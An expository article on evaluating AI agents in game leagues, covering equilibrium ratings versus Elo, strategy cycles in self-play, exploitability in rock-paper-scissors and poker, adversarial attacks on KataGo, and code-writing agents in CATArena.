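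Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, by treating it as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, and each did particularly well on at least one task. The researchers consider the tie appropriate because ranking these models would require a judgement about which tasks matter most. The rating doesn't include that judgement, so a buyer who mostly needs summaries, for example, would have to make it themselves.

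### Hundreds of copies of a hard prompt

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) studies duplicates in evaluations where users submit prompts and a judge compares two models' answers. It uses 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others each choose a model. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ clearly in quality.

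To test the effect of duplicates, Liu and colleagues added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini had been the top model, but its Elo rank fell sharply after 250 additions. Under two clone-invariant equilibrium ratings, it stayed first even after 500. They also tried near-copies, made by adding a little random noise to the results. Clone invariance isn't guaranteed for near-copies, but the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 additions.

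Without the extra prompts, the equilibrium rankings were similar to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places. One of the two equilibrium methods ranked the top three models equally. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers, so the results don't establish that it was the best model.

When Liu and colleagues used ordinary maximum entropy to choose the equilibrium, the copies changed the rankings. They therefore designed an entropy measure that counts identical choices as one and similar choices as partly the same.

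They also found that the three leading models gained most from comparisons with other models in their own families. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may choose which models to release partly by comparing them with their own earlier or smaller ones. If so, a league that averages over all opponents could favour a company that enters several weaker models from the same family as its best one.

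In a simulation, Liu and colleagues added a series of models, each of which had to take first place. Under Elo, the new models specialised in whatever skill was most common among the starting prompts. Under equilibrium ratings, they improved across a wider range of skills. The simulation shows how a rating rule can encourage overfitting to an unbalanced test, but it is weak evidence about real developers because the simulated models were only lists of skill levels.

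But duplicates can also carry information. If 250 people independently ask the same question, that is a reason to give it more weight. Lanctot and colleagues therefore reject invariance to copied tasks, but they still want invariance to copied agents.

### The Werewolf rating

Game Arena uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf, where a model's raw win rate depends partly on which roles it was assigned. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first calculate each model's win rate in each role. They then set up a game similar to Liu and colleagues', in which two players choose models and a third chooses a role.

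If the first model wins 60% of its games as the Seer and the second wins 50%, the first model player gains 10 points and the second loses 10. The role player also gains 10 points, the size of the difference. If the same two models differ by only one point as villagers, the role player gains more by choosing the Seer. The rating therefore gives more weight to roles in which the models' win rates differ more.

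The organisers solve this game for a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. As in the coarse version, a referee draws a combination of choices, but each player now learns their own part and must have no reason to switch. A model's rating is how well it does on average against the models and roles in this distribution. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose this over a Nash equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium might use only one role, which would make the ratings very sensitive to noise in that role's results.

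They also treat each win rate as uncertain and solve the game using the probability that one model's true rate is higher than the other's. However, their formula uses the spread of a single game's result, which doesn't shrink as the models play more games. Win rates of 60% and 50% therefore always give a probability of only 56%.

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
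| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
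| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

The equilibrium rating puts the models in the same order as the Elo ratings in the table, which come from pairwise comparisons. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that the equilibrium rating separates the top models better than a team version of Elo. It has no obvious advantage over the pairwise Elo ratings, since under each method the intervals don't overlap for three of the seven neighbouring pairs.

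The agreement is also weak evidence that the equilibrium rating would handle cycles or clones well, because the full set of Werewolf results contained no cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe ordinary maximum entropy, without Liu and colleagues' adjustment, so the rating probably isn't clone-invariant. Even a clone-invariant rule would start from win rates that depend on the other seven players at the table. If several copies of a gullible model joined, models good at deceiving it would win more often as werewolves, and solving for an equilibrium afterwards couldn't undo that effect.

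The breakdown by role is a clearer benefit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both lost rating points as the Seer, which a single Elo number would not show.

### Why a league might keep Bradley-Terry

Game Arena still uses Bradley-Terry for chess, and there are good reasons to. The ratings predict win rates, which a reader can check against the payoff matrix. The method can also rate players who never played each other, although the schedule then affects the ratings. Equilibrium methods generally need results for every combination. For example, Liu and colleagues collected eight judgements for each pair of models on each prompt, or 544,000 in all.

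Bradley-Terry also responds smoothly to small changes in the results, which matters when each pairing has only 40 games. In both the Werewolf league and Liu and colleagues' original data, Elo gave nearly the same order as the more complicated methods.

Despite that agreement, the choice of rule still matters, because Liu and colleagues' data also showed how far copies could move the top model. A sensible compromise is to publish Bradley-Terry ratings with the full payoff matrix and calculate a clone-invariant rating as a check. If the two rankings differ, the organisers can look for duplicates, cycles or a few close results that might explain the difference.

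## Strategy cycles in games and in self-play training

The three-player cycle in the last two sections was an invented example. Cycles matter to a league only if real players form them, which depends on the game and the players' skill. Cycles also matter in training, because a system that practises only against its latest version can keep beating its predecessors without improving.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

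*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the games people enjoy have a common structure. If all the strategies for a game are arranged by height, with the strongest at the top, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength, the shape should be wide in the middle and narrow at the top and bottom.

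Czarnecki and colleagues start from what keeps people playing a game. Practice has to help, so experienced players should usually beat beginners. A game also needs several styles, so that a player can do badly against an equally skilled opponent whose style counters theirs. The researchers expect these differences in style to matter less as players get stronger. There is also little variety at the lowest skill level, because very few strategies are bad enough to lose to all the others.

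They also proved that the middle can be very wide. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to tell the opponent which strategy it is. Both players then use an agreed table to look up which of them should win, and play on to that result. If each player can send $n$ bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible, the table can hold any pattern of wins among $2^n$ strategies, including a cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

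Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would play Go this way. The proof shows that huge cycles exist, but not that the entrants in a league are likely to be part of one.

### Measuring the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering to measure cycling among actual players. It starts with the managers' game from the last section, in which two managers each pick an entrant from the payoff matrix. The entrants with positive probability in the maximum-entropy equilibrium form the top cluster. The method then removes them and solves the game again for the rest, repeating until no entrants are left.

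If D beats every strategy in the cycle of A, B and C, and E loses to all the others, then D forms the top cluster alone, A, B and C form the next, and E forms the last. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which makes a very small spinning top. Cluster size isn't a pure measure of cycling, though, because strategies that always draw with each other can also share a cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues tried the method on eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and on the video game StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the random seed and how far the programs looked ahead. They also included programs that tried to lose. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape.

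The choice of players probably explains some of that shape. Programs that tried to lose make up much of the bottom. At the top, a program that searches nine moves ahead has solved tic-tac-toe, so changing its random seed should make little difference. The StarCraft strategies were 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. None tried to lose, but the early ones look as if they did because later agents trained to beat them.

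Colonel Blotto and Kuhn poker, which researchers also use to train or test language models, did not fit this pattern. In Blotto, one of the games in the MindGames competition, the clusters kept growing as play got stronger. A strong Blotto player has to be unpredictable about which battlefields get the most troops, so good play involves mixing more strategies. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, looked similar. Cycles therefore may not disappear from a Blotto league as its entrants improve.

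### Human chess players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning-top pattern in games between people. They collected more than a billion games from two chess sites and built their payoff matrices from 120,000 games per month sampled from the larger site, Lichess. They sorted players into rating bands and treated each band as a single strategy. The size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-band cycles both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700.

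The number of games makes this evidence look stronger than it is. A rating band mixes players of many styles, so a cycle among three bands is little evidence that one style counters another. Sanjaya and colleagues also counted any average score above 50% as a win. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 10 points above an opponent should score 51.4%. Over 100 decisive games, the standard error is five percentage points, so the lower-rated player would come out ahead almost 40% of the time.

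When two rating bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the score predicted by the Elo formula. Elo predictions can't contain cycles, and missing games are most likely at the ends of the scale, where there are fewest players. Some of the narrowing at the top and bottom could therefore come from the filled-in scores.

### Go programs and Facebook players

An earlier section described a cycle among two versions of AlphaGo and the older Go program Zen. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found no cycles when they compared AlphaGo versions only with one another, but the cycle appeared when they added Zen. A developer who tests new versions of a program only against earlier ones could easily miss a cycle like this.

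The weakest result in that cycle is Zen's 60% win rate against one of the AlphaGo versions. A 60% win rate is two standard errors above even after about 100 games. Tuyls and colleagues report between 63 and 133 games for each of six other pairings in the same data. If Zen's pairing had a similar number, the cycle is likely but not certain.

They also found a cycle without this uncertainty, in Colonel Blotto games that people played on Facebook. Each player divided 100 troops among five battlefields, and whoever won more battlefields won the game. Three of the eight most popular choices were an even split of 20 each, a split of 33, 33, 32, 1 and 1, and a split of 35, 35, 10, 10 and 10. If players assign these numbers to battlefields at random, the results are as follows.

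| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 32, 1, 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% |
| 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 33, 33, 32, 1, 1 | 90% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 100% |

These rates follow from the rules, so playing more games would not change them. The three splits with the highest win rates on Facebook did not form a cycle, though three strategies are too few to show how cycling changes with strength.

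### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a system starts by playing like B in the invented cycle and repeatedly trains until it beats its current version 90% of the time. It will learn to play like A, then like C, and then like B again. When it plays like C, it loses 90% of its games to the version it started from, even though it won 90% of its games against that version when it played like A.

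Each new version leads its predecessor by 382 rating points. A developer who rated each version only against its predecessor would record a gain of 1,145 points over the three steps, even though the system was back where it began. In a fully transitive game this can't happen, because a version that beats the latest one also beats all those before it.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested how many past opponents a system needs. They started a fixed-size pool with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with a new strategy that beat the pool on average. When several strategies qualified, they chose the weakest to make progress hard. Small pools cycled. Above a certain size, which depended on the game, the pool reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. A pool of one was enough in an artificial game where results followed the Elo formula. In a purely cyclic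 game, no pool size worked.

### From fictitious play to policy-space response oracles

An old remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each new strategy is the one that scores highest against the average of everything the opponent has played so far, called a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, the individual choices keep changing, but their average approaches the equilibrium of one third each. Double oracle instead adds a best response to a Nash equilibrium of the strategies found so far. It always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every strategy first.

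*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) combined these ideas in a method called policy-space response oracles. The system begins with a player that moves at random. In each round, it builds a payoff matrix of all the players so far and uses it to decide how often each should appear as an opponent. Reinforcement learning then trains a new player against that mixture, and the new player is added to the matrix. The method becomes a version of an older one if the mixture gives all the weight to a single opponent, spreads it evenly over past players or follows a Nash equilibrium.

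The choice of weights affects what the new player learns. A player trained only against equilibrium opponents may do badly in situations those opponents never reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every earlier player at least a small chance of being picked as an opponent.

They also measured how badly agents overfit to the partners they train with. They trained pairs of agents in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then matched agents from different runs. Joint-policy correlation compares the combined reward of agents that trained together with that of agents from different runs. This reward dropped most when partners were switched in a laser-tag game, where agents see only part of the map and score by hitting each other. The table compares agents that learned independently with agents trained by a faster approximation of the new method.

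| Map | Training | Reward, same run | Reward, different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | Independent | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% |
| Small 2 | New method | 28.2 | 26.6 | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | Independent | 23.1 | 9.1 | 62.5% |
| Small 3 | New method | 27.0 | 23.5 | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | Independent | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% |
| Small 4 | New method | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15.0% |

On two of the three maps, the new method scored slightly lower with familiar partners and much higher with unfamiliar ones. So a test with training partners alone would have favoured the agents that generalised worse. In two other games, where the agents had little need to coordinate, independent training led to losses of only 0.3% and 2.2%.

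Lanctot and colleagues also tested their new method on a small poker game with a six-card deck. A neural-network form of fictitious play eventually became less exploitable than the new method, so a best response could win less from it. But the new method won more against a set of fixed opponents. A league with many weak entrants rewards players that win heavily against them, even if a specialist could easily beat those players.

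*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) later extended the method beyond two-player zero-sum games. Its version assigns probabilities to whole combinations of players' strategies, so players can coordinate, which they can't do if each player's strategy is drawn separately.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of three kinds of agents. Main agents played a mixture of current and past opponents, with more games against those that were hard to beat. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the whole league. An exploiter didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, because its purpose was to expose a flaw that the main agents could then learn to fix.

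DeepMind tested parts of this design in a simplified setting, with one map and one pairing of the game's three races. Plain self-play produced agents with a high Elo rating, but they were more likely to forget how to beat their own past versions. An evaluation based on Elo alone can therefore miss this forgetting. Adding exploiters made the league harder to exploit.

Czarnecki and colleagues see the exploiters as a way to cover more of the styles at each level of strength. They proved that if the training pool contains a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool must belong to a higher cluster. This result explains why varied opponents help, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular league has enough of them, because in a real game nobody can know whether the pool covers a whole cluster.

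### Core War programs written by a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) studied the same problem in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in shared memory. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the versions that did well in simulated battles.

In their simplest experiment, they evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or tie. But on average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them. The evolved programs overfitted to their opponents, even though those opponents were complete programs with no answer key.

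Kumar and colleagues then ran the process for several rounds, with each new program competing against earlier champions. They compared training against only the last champion with training against up to ten earlier ones. The longer history cut three-program cycles by 77%, in line with the earlier work on StarCraft. They counted any higher score as a win, so some cycles may have come from noise in close pairings.

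Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. On average, later champions beat or tied more of these programs, even in runs where each champion had trained against only the previous one. Cycles and real progress can therefore occur together. Without this test, the cycles would have made the short-history runs look worse than they were.

These results concern programs that a language model wrote, not the model's own play. They may be most relevant to leagues where entrants submit code, because a developer could use the same process to tune a submission against known opponents.

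### False cycles and how to test for real ones

Game Arena's Werewolf results provide more direct evidence about language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight models over the full 31,472 games, but about two on average in random samples of 1,000. In samples as large as the full set, the average fell to 0.047. We would expect this if the models had a true order and the smaller samples were too noisy to recover it.

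A false cycle requires more than one close pairing. Suppose the true order of three models, from strongest to weakest, is A, B, C. If chance reverses only the result between A and B, the order becomes B, A, C, which is still transitive. A cycle appears only if C beats A while the other two results stay the same, or if B beats A and C beats B while A still beats C. False cycles are therefore most likely when all three models are close in strength.

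If three models are equally strong and no pairing ends in a tie, their results have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles. The chance of a false cycle is therefore 25%, however many games they play. Eight equal models form 56 groups of three and would produce 14 such cycles on average. The Werewolf samples contain only two cycles, so even 1,000 games were enough to show much of the order.

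A cycle is only as well established as its weakest result. A good way to test a cycle suspected from one set of games is to have the same three models play new ones. With 40 games per pairing and no draws, each model should win at least 26 against the one it is supposed to beat. A model that is only equal to its opponent would do that about 4% of the time. If all three results must pass, the chance of confirming a false cycle is at most about 4%.

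Finding every cycle in a league requires far more games. Tuyls and colleagues use a standard bound on the error in a measured win rate. If each pairing has $n$ games, the chance that a given rate is wrong by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$$

Game Arena's chess league has 55 pairings, each of which played 40 games. Under the bound, it would take about 1,530 games per pairing to be 95% sure that every measured win rate is within five percentage points of its true value. The bound is conservative, and lopsided pairings need fewer games, but 40 games per pairing are too few to reliably detect cycles among closely matched models.

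The poker league contains a near-cycle. o3 won 52% of its matches against Claude Opus 4.5, Opus won 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet and o3 split their matches evenly. If each block of 100 hands counts as a match, every pairing had 200 matches, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Only Opus's lead over Sonnet is clearly larger than that, so the results are compatible with either a cycle or an ordinary ranking.

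GPT-5 mini's wins over the two Gemini models could also be part of cycles if either Gemini model beat one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash may well have done so, since it made a profit overall, but GPT-5 mini's 55% against it could be due to chance. The 65% against Gemini 3 Pro would be much stronger evidence of a cycle.

### When a new champion is only a different one

A league that drops each champion soon after a new one takes over can cycle through the same strategies, just as a self-play system can. If A leads at first, C can replace it, B can replace C, and then a new model that plays like A can replace B. Every champion wins its decisive games by a wide margin, but after three changes the league has the same kind of champion as at the start. Keeping all three models in the league would reveal the cycle.

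This could happen unintentionally, because developers withdraw old models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list model turnover as an open problem for comparisons over time. A league that can run only recent models resembles the Core War experiments that trained against only the last champion. Each newcomer must beat the current leader, but nobody checks whether it could also beat the leaders from a year ago.

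Strategy cycles are a poor explanation for some leads. In Game Arena's chess league, the two Gemini models were almost 300 points ahead of o3 and even further ahead of the rest, so they weren't just countering one opponent's style. In the poker league, GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against each opponent, so it can't be part of a cycle among those models. A cycle is more plausible when a new model leads by only a few points and gained that lead mainly by beating the previous leader.

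An organiser can check this by matching the new leader against several former champions. If the new leader loses to an old champion that the previous leader beat, that would suggest a cycle, though the loss would need the same test with fresh games. Beating all of them is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't rule out a cycle involving a player from outside the league, as Zen was for the AlphaGo versions.

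## Winning by exploiting particular opponents

A player can rise in a league by exploiting the mistakes of particular opponents, even if its own habits would make it lose badly to an opponent outside the league. A player with no weaknesses may still finish in the middle of the rankings.

### Best responses and exploitability

R226Bot, a deliberately weak rock-paper-scissors program, picks rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. If a win earns one point and a loss loses one, always playing rock against it averages +0.4 points per round, because rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%. Always playing paper averages −0.4, and always playing scissors averages zero. The best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against R226Bot, is to play rock every time, which gains about 400 points in a 1,000-round match.

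The value of a game is the result when both sides play perfectly, and a strategy's exploitability is how much more than that value a best response wins against it. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, so R226Bot's exploitability is 0.4 points per round. A player that chooses at random, with equal probability for each option, has an exploitability of zero because every reply to it averages zero. But it also averages zero against R226Bot and every other bad player. To win points it would have to favour some option, and an opponent could then exploit that.

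Lu's *Rock paper scissors algorithms* gives an example with ten opponents, nine of which play randomly while the tenth always plays rock. If a draw counts as half a win, a random player scores 50% against them and a player that always picks paper scores 55%. Always playing paper would win this league, but an opponent that always played scissors would beat it in every round.

### The rock-paper-scissors contests

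Darse Billings, of the University of Alberta, ran two rock-paper-scissors programming contests, in 1999 and 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Programs had access to all earlier moves in the match but not to their opponent's identity, and they kept no memory between matches. Billings told entrants in advance that some of the programs would be weak.

In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) refused entries that only played randomly and said such a program was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". Random entries also rank near the middle in RPSContest, a later online contest, while the top entries win 80% to 90% of their matches, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

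*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 of the contest programs into a benchmark. The organiser had supplied 18 of them, including R226Bot. Every pair played 1,000 matches. The table shows six programs, with ranks in brackets. The last column is each program's average winnings minus its worst average loss to any of the 43.

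| Program | Average points per match | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 (1) | 4 | 285 (1) |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 (2) | 5 | 250 (2) |
| Halbot | 212 (4) | 176 | 36 (15) |
| Russrocker4 | 172 (8) | 530 | −357 (29) |
| Random play | 0 (27) | 1 | −1 (17) |
| Always rock | −610 (42) | 1,000 | −1,610 (42) |

Random play came 27th by average winnings, although no program could beat it by more than chance. Russrocker4 lost to one opponent by an average of 530 points but still came eighth, because its gains from weaker programs outweighed that loss. A program can win heavily against weak opponents and still lose almost nothing to strong ones, as Greenberg and Iocaine Powder did.

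When winning margins count, a single very weak opponent can help a program a lot. Taking all 1,000 points from one of 43 opponents adds about 23 points to a program's average. Billings let people enter more than one program, but not if one lost heavily to the other, to prevent an author from entering a deliberate loser to help the better program.

Even a program's worst loss in the league understates how badly it would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Lanctot and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning agents against each program separately and recorded the highest score any agent achieved. These highest scores averaged 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the most successful opponent among the 43.

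A strategy can also be unexploitable in theory but exploitable in practice. Tim Dierks wrote Nostradamus, a program that worked out the output of the contest's random-number generator and scored 100% against random play. Billings named it the winner of an unofficial category and kept it out of the main event.

### Two winners in computer poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two scoring rules that reward different kinds of play. The total bankroll score is an entry's average winnings against all the others. The instant runoff removes the lowest-scoring entry, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until one is left.

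Suppose A beats B by 10 chips per match, A beats C by 100, and B beats C by 300. B has the highest average, 145 chips per match to A's 55, because it exploits C so heavily. A runoff that eliminates the biggest loser first removes C and discards the chips won from it, so A wins by beating B.

In the 2012 two-player no-limit event, the University of Alberta's Hyperborean won the runoff and never lost a match, but came second by total bankroll. In IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Hyperborean's developers explain that it wasn't designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Little.Rock won on total bankroll by taking many chips from some of the weaker entries. Grok 4's third place in Game Arena's poker league is a recent example of the same effect.

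The difference was even larger in two-player limit poker in 2010, according to results from the university's Computer Poker Research Group (2010). PULPO won by total bankroll and Rockhopper won the runoff, and neither was in the top three under the other rule. The group apparently prepared a different version of its program for each rule, since its entries appear as Hyperborean-TBR in the bankroll results and Hyperborean-IRO in the runoff results.

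### How exploitable the best poker programs were

The runoff gives less weight to weak opponents, but each program still plays only the others that entered. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested how much a purpose-built opponent could win from programs that had done well in the competition.

Local best response approximates an exact best response, which required too much computation in no-limit poker. It begins by treating every pair of private cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it checks how often the opponent's strategy would take that action with each possible hand and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody bets again after the opponent responds.

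For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the method has an even chance of winning if it checks. Checking is worth 50 chips. If it bets 100, the opponent folds 40% of the time. Otherwise the method wins 45% of the time, because the opponent keeps its better hands. The bet is worth

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 100) = 61$$

chips, so the method bets.

Local best response plays legal poker, so a true best response must win at least as much on average. The winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, apart from sampling error. Lisý and Bowling measured these winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of the big blind and the small blind. The table shows the largest loss they found for each program, with 95% margins of error.

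| Program | Loss to local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 ± 122 |

All four lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, by contrast, the matches among the top three programs, which included Slumbot and Act1, were all decided by less than 24 on the same scale. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

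The programs played well against each other partly because they had similar designs. Each one solved a simplified version of poker that grouped similar hands, then used that solution in the full game. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to this grouping. Their method could win heavily using only bets that the simplified games included, so unusual bet sizes weren't the main problem.

An ordinary competitor couldn't use this method during a match because the method requires the opponent's exact strategy for every possible hand. It can also miss weaknesses. Against a program that distinguished every hand but considered few bet sizes, the method lost 536 when limited to those sizes, while a full best response with the same limit would have won 90. The method won 2,403 against the same program when it had 56 bet sizes available.

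### Beating KataGo with a weak Go player

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human under ordinary conditions. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

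Wang and colleagues trained another program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This required the ability to run KataGo on any position, but the researchers didn't use its weights. Training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, then to versions that searched more positions before each move.

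The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified version.

They repeated the attack against this version and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Against the original KataGo, the adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% of games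 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

But the adversary loses to human amateurs. It trained only to exploit KataGo's mistakes, so its strategy fails against opponents who notice the threat to the ring, as ordinary players easily do. The result is a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle links players of very different general strength, unlike the cycles that the spinning-top hypothesis describes.

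A league would probably not reveal the weakness. The adversary would probably finish near the bottom of a field of good Go players, and developers have little reason to enter such a program. Even if one did, KataGo could lose every game to it and still score 95% by beating 19 other opponents. Go players had also used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had discovered these weaknesses.

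The adversary transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but the weakness was much more widespread. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person could adjust the plan to each program's replies, while the adversary's play was still tailored to KataGo's.

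### Defences against known attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring. This soon stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the defended program and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer network instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

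| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
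| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but its win rate fell to 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. The program that had gone through nine rounds also beat all the earlier adversaries, usually losing only a few percent of games. However, it didn't learn a general defence against rings, and small changes to the stones inside the ring that made little difference to a human could still defeat it.

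This is overfitting to known opponents, and it also affects any league that adds a fixed adversary to test robustness. Once developers can train against that adversary, a high score shows only that a program can beat it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack was easy compared with finding a new one, so a league would have to keep looking for new attacks.

The transformer results suggest that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that expose its mistakes. Training against a varied population might help, as AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test this in Go.

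### Agents that read their rivals' code

Some leagues let entrants study their opponents, so exploiting those opponents becomes part of the test. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents wrote programs to play Gomoku (five in a row), chess, bridge and Texas hold'em. In the first round, each agent received only the rules and a minimal example program. After each round, all the agents received the match logs, the leaderboard and one another's code, and could revise their programs. The experiments had at most four rounds.

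An agent's starting score is its first program's average win rate against the other first programs. To measure improvement, Fu and colleagues compare every version with all the versions that any agent wrote in any round:

$$A(v) = \frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{u \neq v} w(v,u)$$

Here $A(v)$ is the average win rate of version $v$, $V$ is the total number of versions, and $w(v,u)$ is version $v$'s win rate against version $u$. The improvement score is the slope of the best-fitting line through an agent's averages. Averages of 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% over four rounds would give a slope of seven percentage points per round.

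Fu and colleagues found that the agents with the best first programs didn't always improve the most. They also report that agents had trouble learning from their own results and from other agents' code at the same time.

The improvement score doesn't show how much of the gain would hold against new opponents. With eight agents and four rounds, each program has 31 opponents. An agent writing its fourth-round program had access to the code of 24 of them, all from earlier rounds. A first-round program faces 24 opponents from later rounds, whose authors had access to its code. An agent could therefore get a positive slope just by adding counters to its rivals' habits, while its first program lost to counters its rivals had written.

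An agent could also copy the best program, which can be good engineering and may well improve play against new opponents. Greenberg, the winner of the second rock-paper-scissors contest, extended the design of Iocaine Powder, the winner of the first, and had better results across the 43 programs. But copying is a different skill from finding a good strategy, and the slope doesn't distinguish between them.

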